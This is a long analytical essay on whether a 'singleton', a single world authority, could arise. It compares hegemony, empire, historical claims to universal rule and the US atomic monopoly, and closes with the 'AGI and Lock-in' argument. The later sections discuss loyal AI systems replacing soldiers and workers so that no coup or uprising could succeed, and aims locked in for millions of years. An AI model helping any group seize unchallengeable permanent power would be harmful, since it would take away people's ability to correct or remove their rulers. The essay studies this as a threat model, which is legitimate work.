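- Under hegemony, one power largely sets the terms on which states deal with one another, but they govern themselves.
- Under suzerainty, the weaker states also accept the leading power as their overlord, as Korea and Vietnam did with Ming China.
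- Under dominion, the centre partly determines how the others are governed, though they remain separate states. The Soviet Union had this kind of control over much of eastern Europe.
- Under empire, the centre administers other societies directly.

Watson's last category is narrower than Nexon and Wright's idea of empire, since a territory that keeps its own prince might belong under dominion.

This spectrum measures how deeply a centre controls its subjects. A singleton must also have no independent rivals, so it isn't simply a more extreme kind of empire. Belgium once governed the Congo directly, but it was a small power among much larger ones. The night-watchman AI would interfere much less in its subjects' affairs and would still be a singleton, because no government could defy it on the matters it enforced.

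| Order | Outside rivals | Control of internal affairs | Ability to stop others arming | Can subjects leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolarity | Independent states, all much weaker | None required | Sometimes, against weak states | Other states are not subjects |
| Hegemony | Possible outside the group it leads | Little or none | Often, within that group | Sometimes, if they accept the consequences |
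| Empire | Usually some beyond its borders | Extensive, directly or through local rulers | Usually within its borders | Only with permission or by successful revolt |
| Singleton | None within reach | Over major features, as far as it chooses | Yes, wherever arming could threaten it | Only if they cannot become a threat |

A hegemon whose leadership extended to every state would come closest to a singleton. If it could stop any state from arming against it, it would have the first of Bostrom's two powers. If it could also tax the states or redraw their borders, it would have the second, even if it never did so.

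### Strength without authority

A world is called unipolar based on a comparison of its states' resources, whereas a singleton requires one agency that has the final say and can enforce it. Monteiro writes that unipolarity describes the distribution of power, not the strategy of the strongest state. That state might try to preserve existing borders and alliances or change them in its own favour, or it might ignore them. If it ignored them, the world would still be unipolar, but nobody would be coordinating it.

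A singleton could also exist where no member was especially strong. Suppose 100 countries each supplied 1% of the world's soldiers to a joint command that all the soldiers obeyed. The command could overrule any of those countries.

### The United States after 1991

The United States led by a very wide margin in the two decades after the Cold War. Monteiro put its defence spending at close to half of the world total and judged its ocean-going navy superior to all others combined. Its military research budget alone equalled 80% of China's total defence spending. Mohan (2026) estimates in *The Multipolar Delusion* that the US spent about $1 trillion on defence in 2025, still more than the next several powers combined.

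This strength did not give the United States the kind of control in the last row of the table. It overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, but it could not have done the same in Russia or China without risking a catastrophe. Any member of NATO, its main alliance, can leave on a year's notice. It could sometimes stop a weaker state from arming, and in June 2025 it bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. But India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006, all against American wishes.

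#### Why nuclear deterrence mattered

Monteiro lists eight nuclear powers besides the United States: Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. He counts each as able to deter any other state, which requires a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. All had smaller economies than the United States, and none could send forces around the world on the same scale.

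These arsenals kept the United States from having Bostrom's first power. It could deter a Russian nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, but it could not take away Russia's ability to launch one, so its survival depended partly on decisions made in Moscow. Russia's arsenal also deterred the United States, which could not make Russia disarm or overrule it on anything Russia's leaders would fight a nuclear war over.

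One way to escape this dependence would have been to destroy Russia's weapons before it could use them. Monteiro gives the United States a chance of doing so, but even an attack that destroyed almost every warhead could end in disaster. Suppose Russia had 1,000 warheads and the attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average ten would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 23,000. Against a country with only 20 warheads, the same attack would have an 82% chance of destroying them all. Small arsenals are therefore less reliable deterrents, but few governments would accept the remaining 18% chance of losing a city.

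A large technological lead could change this. A state that could track every launcher, and shoot down the few missiles that escaped, would no longer have to rely on its rivals' restraint. Bostrom thinks an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) could stop others from catching up in the technologies most important to its security. The United States has not been in that position. Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that the United States must accommodate the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China, to preserve its military lead.

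#### Taxation and territory

The United States also lacked Bostrom's second power, effective control over major features of its domain, though Mohan describes trade deals from 2025 that look a little like taxation. Under the threat of tariffs, Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $300 billion, and both gave Washington some say over how to use the money.

But the United States had to negotiate for these sums, and other countries resisted. India refused many American demands. China restricted its exports of rare-earth elements, which American manufacturers needed, and the two countries agreed to de-escalate. The United States did not control who held which territory either. As Mohan notes, Russia annexed large parts of Ukraine and China reclaimed land in the South China Sea, although the United States had criticised both.

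Mohan still concludes that, for now, no country or coalition can stop the United States. If he means that none can prevent it from seizing a foreign leader or imposing tariffs, he may be right. A singleton would also need to be able to stop everyone else from doing things that threaten it.

### Is the world still unipolar?

The Munich Security Conference notes that scholars disagree about how many great powers, or "poles", the world has today. Much of the disagreement is about how strong a state must be to count as one.

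Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that the United States had become less dominant over the previous 20 years but was still safely in first place. They later defended this view in *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023), which defined polarity as the distribution of resources that states can use to pursue their aims and said that the world was closer to unipolarity than to any alternative.

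Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, objected that great powers have never needed to match the leading state. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all counted as poles although each was much weaker than the strongest state of its time. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former US State Department official, replies in the same paper that Brooks and Wohlforth were wrong to leave out the European Union. The EU's economy was worth $17.8 trillion, compared with $19.4 trillion for China and $26.9 trillion for the United States.

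Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, tried to determine how strong a state must be to count as a great power by measuring the states on an agreed list of great powers between 1820 and 1990. Some had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's economic output, and the Soviet Union at its peak had about 44% of America's. China now exceeds the Soviet peak on most measures, so Lind concludes that the world has two great powers. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, again counts only China and the United States as great powers.

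Mohan's definition of a pole is much stricter. A state must be able to project military power across the world, lead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, and absorb shocks to the whole international system. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's, but Mohan thinks China lacks the bases and alliances it would need. He therefore counts only the United States as a pole, while *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* also counts China and Russia.

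Lind's threshold is more useful for judging whether a single state could take over the world, because a rival could prevent a takeover without being an equal. But even this threshold is too high. North Korea would not qualify as a great power under any of these definitions, yet it is on Monteiro's list of states that can deter the United States. The number of poles is therefore a poor guide to how close the world is to a singleton, since the world could have one pole for a century and still contain several states that nobody could safely coerce.

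### How often does one state come to dominate?

A unipolar power would have little hope of conquering the world if other states always combined against it. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will form alliances or build up forces when one of them threatens to dominate the rest. Kenneth Waltz, one of the theory's best-known proponents, thought that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". European history seems to support him, since balancing has defeated repeated attempts at long-term domination there for a thousand years (Oxford University Press, 2019).

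Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked for evidence elsewhere. Their project produced eight case studies, two of them about Rome, which also appear in the book by Kaufman and colleagues. They cover the following systems:

- the Middle East in the time of Assyria, 900–600 BC
- Greece and Persia in the fifth century BC
- the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome
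- India, about 600–232 BC
- China in the centuries before its unification in 221 BC
- the Americas, AD 1400–1800
- East Asia, AD 1300–1900

Balancing often failed. Kaufman and colleagues write that in their cases the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Their book also compares these cases with a larger set of historical data. *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), a blog summary of the book, reports its argument that balancing has played a role only about half of the time.

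Part of the explanation is that a kingdom may leave its neighbours to fight a distant conqueror, which is the same free-rider problem that weakens environmental treaties. Some states join the conqueror to share the spoils. Others are more afraid of the kingdom next door, or cannot tell which of several ambitious powers is the most dangerous. A skilful conqueror can deepen these divisions by bribing officials and offering separate deals.

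States can also try to balance by copying the conqueror's army or tax system, but people who benefit from the old arrangements may block the reforms. Meanwhile, the conqueror may grow stronger with each victory. Kaufman and colleagues summarise the political scientist Robert Gilpin's argument that in agricultural societies, wealth and power followed directly from control of land. An empire able to administer new territory well could therefore use it to pay for the next conquest.

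The eight cases are strong evidence against Waltz's claim, which was meant to apply everywhere. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a scholar's blog post about a review of four books, likewise concludes that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. But the eight cases are not a random sample of history, so "about half" is not an estimate of the probability that balancing will fail in future.

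#### Why regional dominance is not enough

Regional domination seems to have been common, but it does not amount to a singleton. Kaufman and colleagues classify a system as hierarchical if one state dominates *most* of it. They call the Roman Empire the archetype of a single empire dominating a whole system, but note that it had neighbours outside its control, from the Picts in Scotland to the Parthian Empire in the east.

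Expansion can even create new rivals outside the region an empire has conquered. When an empire absorbs its borderlands, it starts to put pressure on tribes it had previously ignored. They may respond by forming states, or an established power further away may become involved. In modern Europe, Russia and the United States entered from the edges of the system and helped to stop states at its centre from dominating it.

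The 2007 findings weaken one argument against the singleton hypothesis by showing that threatened states often fail to unite in time. But most ancient states needed allies to resist a powerful conqueror, and those allies could refuse to fight. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can deter a conqueror by itself, which may make the whole world harder to dominate now than a region was in ancient times, at least until some technology overcomes deterrence.

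### An empire with no rival in reach

An empire could be a singleton without ruling the whole Earth if it ruled every society it could reach and oceans that nobody could cross separated it from the rest of the world. Distant singletons could coexist in the universe in the same way.

An empire's rulers might be wrong to think that they had no rivals, because a society they cannot reach may be able to reach them. In 1500 the Inca had no ships that could sail to Spain, but Spanish ships could already cross the Atlantic, and by 1533 Spaniards had taken the Inca capital. For Bostrom's first power, it matters who could reach the empire, even if the empire could not reach them or did not know they existed.

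An empire that really had no outside rivals might still face internal ones. It would need governors and generals to run its distant provinces, and would have to give them money and troops. If news of a revolt took 30 days to reach the capital and an army took 90 days to march back, a rebel governor would have four months to prepare. The centre might still win the war if the local garrison joined the revolt, but it would have failed to prevent the threat.

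To be a singleton, a universal empire would have to control its own officials well enough to rule out both usurpation and secession. If a general seized the throne but left the empire's laws and borders unchanged, whether the same agency remained at the top would depend on whether that agency was the emperor or the office. If a governor broke away and kept a province, the empire would more clearly cease to be the single highest authority, because it would have an independent rival within reach.

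## Why did no historical claim to universal rule produce a singleton?

Rulers have claimed to govern the whole world for more than four thousand years, but none has come close to doing so. A ruler could make the claim with only a title, a poem or a letter, but creating a singleton would have required enough soldiers, officials and money to disarm every rival within reach and keep control of distant provinces.

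Rulers could also keep a claim after losing the power to enforce it. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured the areas of past states on historical maps. He estimates that in 885 the Abbasid caliphs were the formal overlords of 8.3 million square kilometres but controlled only 1.8 million.

The table compares eight claimants. The land shares are based mainly on figures from Taagepera, who puts the world's dry land outside Antarctica at 133 million square kilometres.

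| Claimant | Claim | Largest share of the world's land | Rivals it could not remove | What limited or ended its power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkad (Mesopotamia) | King Naram-Sin called himself "king of the four quarters" | Under 1% | Peoples of the Zagros mountains | Revolts and invasion, about 2150 BC |
| Achaemenid Persia | Cyrus called himself "king of the world" | 4% | Greek city-states, Scythians | Conquest by Alexander, 330 BC |
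| Rome | In Virgil's *Aeneid*, Jupiter grants the Romans "empire without end" | Under 5% | Parthia and later Persia, Germanic peoples | Civil wars and invasions; the last western emperor fell in 476 |
| China | The emperor had authority over "all under heaven" | 11% (1790) | Steppe powers, later Russia and Britain | Conquests from the north, defeats by industrial powers |
| Mongols | Güyük Khan claimed every land from sunrise to sunset | 18% (1309) | Egypt, Delhi, Japan | Quarrels over the succession |
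| Papacy | Boniface VIII declared in 1302 that nobody could be saved without submitting to the pope | Under 0.1% | France, Orthodox and Muslim rulers | No army strong enough to enforce the claim |
| Charles V | His chancellor urged him towards "universal monarchy" | 2–3% | France, the Ottomans, Protestant princes | He divided his lands when he abdicated |
| Britain | No formal claim to rule everyone | 27% (1920) | The United States, Russia, Germany, Japan | Two world wars and colonial independence movements |

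Taagepera gives no figure for Charles V's reign. This estimate includes the Inca and Aztec empires, which Spain was then conquering, along with Spain's earlier possessions and Charles's other lands in Europe. The Ottoman Empire was probably larger than all these lands combined.

These areas are rough because Taagepera relies on the coloured patches in historical atlases, which often include land that a government barely controlled. *More People, Fewer States* (2024), a book by Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok, describes much of the Mongol Empire as thinly populated land that was only superficially held. Figures for ancient empires are even less certain. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) points to an entry in a related list that gives the Medes, a people of ancient Iran, 2.8 million square kilometres in about 585 BC.

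Empires usually had a larger share of the world's people than of its land, because they grew where people already lived. Two thousand years ago, Rome and Han China together ruled up to half of humanity, according to Scheidel's *Rome and China* (2009). Taagepera estimates that the territory of modern China had 37% of the world's people in 1800. Protothema's *The biggest Empires in human history (infographic)* (2019) reports that Britain ruled 412 million people in 1913, or 23% of the world's population.

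Guinness World Records' *Largest empire by percentage of world population* gives Achaemenid Persia a higher share, 44%, based on 49.4 million people out of 112.4 million in about 480 BC. These figures are much too precise. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Achaemenid Empire* describes a historian's months-long attempt to estimate the empire's population to within a factor of two or three. If Persia had half as many people as Guinness supposes, and the population of the rest of the world were unchanged, its share would fall to 28%.

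Even if the higher figure is right, more than half of humanity lived outside the empire. No ruler in the table governed much more than a quarter of the world's land or, as far as anyone can tell, a majority of its people.

### What the claims meant

Some rulers intended their claims literally. In 1245 Pope Innocent IV wrote to the Mongols, asking them to stop attacking Christians and saying he wanted peace. According to WordDisk's *Cum non solum*, he may not have known that the Mongols used the same word for peace and subjection. Güyük Khan replied the following year, in a letter reprinted in Macmillan's *Contrasting Views*. He ordered the pope to come in person, at the head of all the princes, and serve him. If the pope refused, Güyük would treat him as an enemy. He argued that nobody could have conquered so much "contrary to the command of God", so his victories proved his right to rule.

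Güyük could not enforce this order. He died in 1248 without invading western Europe, and no pope ever submitted. But his demand was credible, because Mongol armies had already reached Hungary and destroyed several states whose rulers had refused similar demands.

Boniface VIII made his claim in *Unam Sanctam*, a papal decree, during a quarrel with Philip IV of France about how much power kings had over the clergy. He wrote that spiritual authority could judge earthly rulers. Like Güyük, he appealed to God, but he had no comparable army. In 1303 Philip's agents and their Italian allies seized Boniface in his home town of Anagni, and he died a few weeks later.

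Universal monarchy was more modest in practice than its name suggests. Charles V's chancellor, Mercurino di Gattinara, hoped that Charles would unite and lead the Christian world, which excluded the Ottomans. Even Christian rulers resisted. France fought Charles repeatedly and at times cooperated with the Ottomans against him.

#### China and its equals

Chinese emperors could claim to be at the centre of the world while making treaties with rulers they could not defeat. Around 1000, the Song dynasty controlled roughly 3 million square kilometres. The Liao dynasty, founded by the Khitan people, held a similar area to the north. A Liao invasion in 1004 ended in stalemate, and the two sides made peace in January 1005.

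Under the Treaty of Chanyuan, the Song sent the Liao 200,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 ounces of silver a year. Both sides accepted the existing border, and the two emperors addressed each other as brothers. Each court now recognised the other's ruler as an emperor, although in theory there could be only one Son of Heaven. Song officials avoided calling the payments tribute, and the Song court continued to receive tribute missions from weaker states.

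The peace lasted for more than a century. Then the Song helped the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, destroy the Liao, and the Jurchen then captured the Song capital in 1127. A peace agreed in 1141 required the Song emperor to describe himself as the Jurchen ruler's subject. The Song continued to claim the mandate of Heaven throughout, so the claim is almost useless as evidence of what they controlled.

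### Why universal rule kept failing

#### Messages and armies were slow

The friar who carried Innocent's letter set out in spring 1245 and reached the Mongol court by August 1246. A few years later, another friar's round trip took most of three years, according to an introduction to *William of Rubruck's Account of the Mongols*. Official Mongol riders were much faster because they could change horses at relay stations, but an army could not travel that way.

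Faster messages allowed larger empires. Taagepera found that the largest empires grew suddenly in about 600 BC, which he attributes to better ways of governing at a distance. The Persians, for example, used relay stations. The telegraph later let governments send orders across the world almost at once. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) divides the growth of the largest empires into three phases that reflect the speed of messages.

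But slow messages cannot be the whole explanation, because the European empires broke up after the telegraph had spread around the world. Taagepera measures this with an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are each state's share of the world's land. Three equal states give an *N* of 3, and so do four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5%. A single world state would give an *N* of 1. By this measure the world had 9 states in 1925, when the British Empire was near its largest, and 24 in 1995.

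#### Rulers depended on local people

Because a governor with troops could rebel, Chinese rulers divided authority in each province among three officials who watched one another, and they moved officials often. The caliphs were less successful. Córdoba broke away in 756 and North Africa by 800, and in 945 the caliphs lost political control altogether.

By the late nineteenth century, Britain could send orders to India within hours, but it still relied on Indian soldiers and clerks to carry them out and Indian taxpayers to fund them. Indian sailors mutinied in February 1946, when Britain was short of money after the Second World War and faced a mass independence movement. Britain left India in August 1947.

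#### Rulers died

The Mongols had no settled rule for choosing a successor. After Möngke Khan died in 1259, two of his brothers fought for the throne, and the western parts of the empire became largely autonomous. The parts formally reunited for the last time in 1309. Taagepera estimates that the largest state left after the final break-up covered 11 million of the empire's 24 million square kilometres.

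Charles V inherited most of his empire, and he divided it between his son and his brother. Both were Habsburgs and usually allies, but neither had to obey the other.

#### Some peoples were out of reach

No ancient empire knew about everyone it claimed to rule. Rome and Han China had only vague reports of each other, and neither knew that the Americas existed. Not knowing about the Americas would not have stopped either from being a singleton under Bostrom's definition, since no American state could have reached them. Nearby rivals are much stronger evidence that ancient empires were not singletons. In about 180 BC, the Xiongnu, nomads to the north of China, briefly controlled 9 million square kilometres, more than the Han did even at their peak.

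#### Rivals copied successful weapons

An army with a new weapon could conquer its neighbours, but others eventually learned to use it too. Light cavalry helped create larger states in the Middle East in about 600 BC. It took 400 years to reach China, where the Qin used it to defeat their rivals. Later weapons spread much faster. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

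### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No other state has had sole possession of such a powerful weapon. If the United States had stopped everyone else from building them, it could have threatened any government without fear of nuclear retaliation, and might have gained control over all of them.

It considered giving up the monopoly instead. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan in June 1946. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would:

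- own or manage all atomic activities that could endanger world security;
- license and inspect all the others;
- bring the world's uranium and thorium under its control;
- have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system was working. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Baruch thought a debate would take too long, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might be able to build a bomb within a year.

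Baruch's Authority would not have been a singleton, because it would have had no stock of bombs and no army. Baruch left the nations to agree on penalties and did not explain who would carry them out. Punishing a great power would have meant a war that other great powers would have had to fight.

The Authority's plants would also have been spread around the world. One reason, given in the American report on which Baruch based his plan, was that each of the main powers would have some of the plants if the system broke down, so none would be left helpless (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Spreading the plants would have made the plan safer to join, but it would also have made it easier for members to become nuclear rivals again.

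#### Why the plan failed

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. In December the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

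The order mattered because each side's plan would have made the other take its main risk first. Baruch wanted an early survey of uranium, which would have revealed Soviet resources while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that his country was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, and would then decide whether to continue the game. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone had shown that inspections worked.

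Inspection was a problem whatever the order of steps. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections that would have been thorough enough to reassure the United States without the Soviet Union seeing them as a threat to its existence. They conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have been enough.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them influence. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme.

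#### What Russell proposed

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly to create a world authority while it still could. David Blitz examines his statements in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* In an October 1945 article, Russell proposed that the United States form a confederation with its own armed forces and press the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet Union refused after being given time to consider, he thought war would be justified and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". He expected the confederation to be "invincible" whether the Soviet Union joined or lost the war.

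Russell's confederation comes much closer to a singleton than Baruch's Authority, because it would have had the power to defeat any state that defied it. Russell wanted to limit the confederation to international security and let countries keep their own forms of government.

People still disagree about whether Russell called for a preventive war. According to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote privately in September 1945 that preventive war was the only way to save the world but that he would never advocate it. Nigel Lawson, later a British finance minister, heard Russell speak at Westminster School in 1948 and remembered him recommending a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Russell had been describing what would follow if Soviet aggression continued. Blitz argues that Russell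 wanted to threaten war in order to avoid it. By contrast, the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured bombing at once, whatever the Soviet Union did.

Blitz's distinction matters more for judging Russell than for judging whether his plan could have worked. Stalin might have rejected the threat, and the United States would then have had to fight or back down. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that public threats could make it harder for Soviet leaders to give way, because they cared about their prestige.

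Albert Einstein suggested inviting the Soviet Union to join a world government and starting without it if it refused. His plan avoided the threat of war, but a refusal would have left the most important rival outside until it chose to join.

### Could the United States have kept its monopoly?

To keep its monopoly, the United States would have had to find and stop every serious bomb programme and make sure nobody started again, and it was badly equipped to do any of this.

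The United States had few atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe put the world's stock at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. The Soviet Union covered more than 22 million square kilometres, and 20 bombs could have destroyed several of its cities without destroying its army. American forces had shrunk too much after the war to defend western Europe against a Soviet invasion. Russell had assumed that a few atomic bombs would end any war quickly, but the war might instead have been long, with the Soviet army occupying the countries that the confederation was supposed to include.

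American intelligence was also poor. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and could not use poor ore without a revolution in extraction methods. In 1946 the US Air Force dismissed newspaper reports that Soviet engineers were copying an American heavy bomber, but three copies appeared at an air show the following year. The first Soviet atomic test surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The US Air Force could hardly have been sure of destroying the Soviet bomb programme without knowing how far it had progressed.

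The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American atomic bomb project, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Even without spies, other countries knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. Two senior American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years and that the United States could not control all the raw materials.

A war with the United States in 1946 or 1947 might have delayed the Soviet bomb. Soviet engineers were struggling to build their first experimental reactor in 1946, and heavy bombing of Soviet industry would have left them with fewer resources. But the United States would have needed inspectors throughout the Soviet Union for decades, and probably an army of occupation, to make the delay permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe include a successful preventive strike among the "most distant" ways that history could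 have gone differently.

Defeating the Soviet Union would not have removed every possible rival. Britain tested a nuclear bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States would have had to stop its own allies from building bombs, or persuade them to accept a joint authority that they could not leave. It could probably have extended its nuclear monopoly by several years, but it seems very unlikely that it could have made the monopoly permanent with the weapons and intelligence of the time.

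The American government also did not want to try. NSC-68, a major review of its policy in 1950, rejected a surprise attack as repugnant to many Americans and added that a good international order would be hard to create after such a war.

### What the failures imply for the future

Most of the rulers who claimed universal rule over the past four thousand years had no means of governing the whole Earth, so their failures are little evidence of whether a future state with such means could become a singleton. A Mongol khan, for example, could not have watched every workshop in Europe, even if his generals were completely loyal.

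Some of the old limits no longer apply. Messages now cross the world in less than a second, and satellites photograph places that American planners could not see in 1947. Obedient AI systems might also let a ruler depend much less on local people.

Other limits remain or have become stricter. Knowledge of a new weapon now spreads faster, and nuclear deterrence would make a plan like Russell's far more dangerous today. Any technology that rivals could develop in secret would bring back the inspection problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

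The long-term trend in the size of states is only a weak guide. In 1997, Taagepera projected from five thousand years of data that a single world state would emerge in about the year 4000. Taagepera and Nemčok later moved the date to about 5000 and thought a world state highly unlikely much before 3000. Even this slow trend may have stopped. *Population Density, and Connecting World and Top State Populations* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) shows the most populous state's share of humanity rising until 1800 and falling afterwards. Taagepera also pointed out that empires often grew by absorbing nearly empty land such as steppe, desert and tundra. Since almost all of this land now belongs to some state, setting a new record for size would require taking territory from another state or merging with it.

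These projections would be a poor guide if a new technology gave one group a large enough lead, because they average over periods in which no one had such a lead. They also count states, and an AI guardian or a binding alliance could become a singleton without changing today's borders.

The historical cases are therefore mainly evidence that an ambitious ruler with a large army is not enough to create a singleton. Each ruler still had rivals outside the empire, and the nuclear monopoly ended before anyone had tried to use it to control the world. Because no case continued past the defeat of the last rival, they are much better evidence about how hard a singleton is to create than about how long one would last.

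## What would make a singleton permanent?

To become a permanent singleton, a dominant power would have to defeat its current rivals and also prevent future threats, such as a rival with a new weapon or a successor with different aims. In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, but it could not stop Soviet scientists from working on a Soviet bomb.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make this kind of prevention possible. They make three claims:

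- An institution could store detailed aims for millions of years without losing any information.
- It could build AI systems that would, with high probability, pursue those aims competently until something outside stopped them or the aims themselves required them to stop.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

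These are claims about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution. They think it could be good or bad, since it might protect basic human rights or preserve a tyrant's wishes.

In this argument, an institution is dominant if it has uncontested military and economic superiority and tries to keep it. Much of the argument depends on the assumption that such an institution can produce as many reliably aligned AI systems as it needs.

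### What ended past regimes

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of instability in past governments. The causes overlap and the list is incomplete, but a singleton still exposed to any of them could hardly be permanent.

#### Foreign intervention

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a state without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

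This cause would stop only if no independent society remained within reach. A singleton meets that condition by definition, though it might stop meeting it if people settled in space.

Even without foreign states, people in a badly run region could compare their region with a better one if the singleton kept different societies within it, as Bostrom suggests. These comparisons would make the singleton's mistakes easier to correct, but its original policies would be less likely to last.

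#### Ageing and succession

When a ruler dies, the next one may want something different. Caplan examines this problem in the book chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008; extracts in Econlib, 2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's. Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

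Caplan argues that a totalitarian state competing with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn about them, or it will fall dangerously far behind. But leaders who learn about freer countries may stop believing in their own system. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary* summarises Caplan as saying that the Soviet Union suffered a loss of nerve that began after Stalin and ended with Gorbachev.

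A world government would escape the dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with. Caplan therefore thinks the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. He guesses that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more (quoted in Econlib, 2008).

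Longer lives might help solve the problem of succession, but people disagree about how much. Stalin had a programme that aimed to make him immortal. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if the programme had succeeded. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagreed on the same podcast. He had fitted a statistical model to data on past political leaders and estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Dictators also lose power through coups, revolts and wars, which a cure for ageing would not prevent.

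In an online discussion of *Against immortality*, a participant replied that the average dictator matters less than the rare one who could keep an "ironclad grasp" on a country for a thousand years. An average can hide such cases. If 98% of dictators gained nothing and 2% ruled for another 200 years, the average gain would still be four years. If that 2% ruled for another 1,000 years, the average gain would be 20 years, well above Sandberg's estimate. But every leader in the data aged, so the data are very weak evidence of how long the most secure dictators would last without aging. One such ruler in control of the whole world would be enough to make a singleton last that long.

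Succession would stop causing change only if rulers did not die or each successor had the same aims. Medicine might one day prevent ageing, but a person who lived for 10,000 years could still change their aims. An AI system would not age, and copies in many places would protect it against accidents and assassination.

#### New technology

New technologies can change what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

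This cause would disappear once civilisation had invented every major technology, a point that Bostrom calls technological maturity. It might become harmless much earlier, because an invention is most likely to change who holds power when competing groups are fairly evenly matched. If one group were already a thousand times stronger than any other, an invention that doubled a rival's strength would make little difference.

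Even a strong institution may not always be able to stay in power, do what its citizens want, and leave their beliefs alone. If a new way of communicating leads the citizens to want a different government, the institution will have to give up one of these aims. A dictatorship that cared only about power would not have this problem, so a ruthless singleton may be easier to make permanent than a benevolent one.

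#### Internal rebellion

Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces start them or choose not to stop them. Loyal AI systems could replace these forces, and could also run power stations and factories, so a general strike would not bring the institution down.

Other rebellions succeed even though the regime's supporters oppose them. To rule these out, the institution would have to be so much stronger than its population that no uprising could win.

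An institution that was safe from rebellion could still let people change its policies or leaders by voting. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few processes it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A world democracy of this kind could be a permanent singleton without binding its citizens to the founders' opinions.

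### How could an institution preserve its aims?

Written instructions leave a great deal out. The Bible, for example, does not record enough of its writers' views for anyone to know what they would have thought about gene editing. If whole brain emulation worked, an institution with AGI could keep copies of its founders and ask them about new cases. Otherwise, it could store an AI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length.

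#### Copies and majority votes

Stored data can decay and computers make mistakes, but an institution could correct most of these errors by keeping several copies and following the majority. Suppose three copies of a system answer the same yes-or-no question, and each has an independent chance *p* of being wrong. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

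3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is 1%, this comes to 0.0298%, or about 1 in 3,400. More copies reduce the error much further.

| Independent copies, each wrong 1% of the time | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% |
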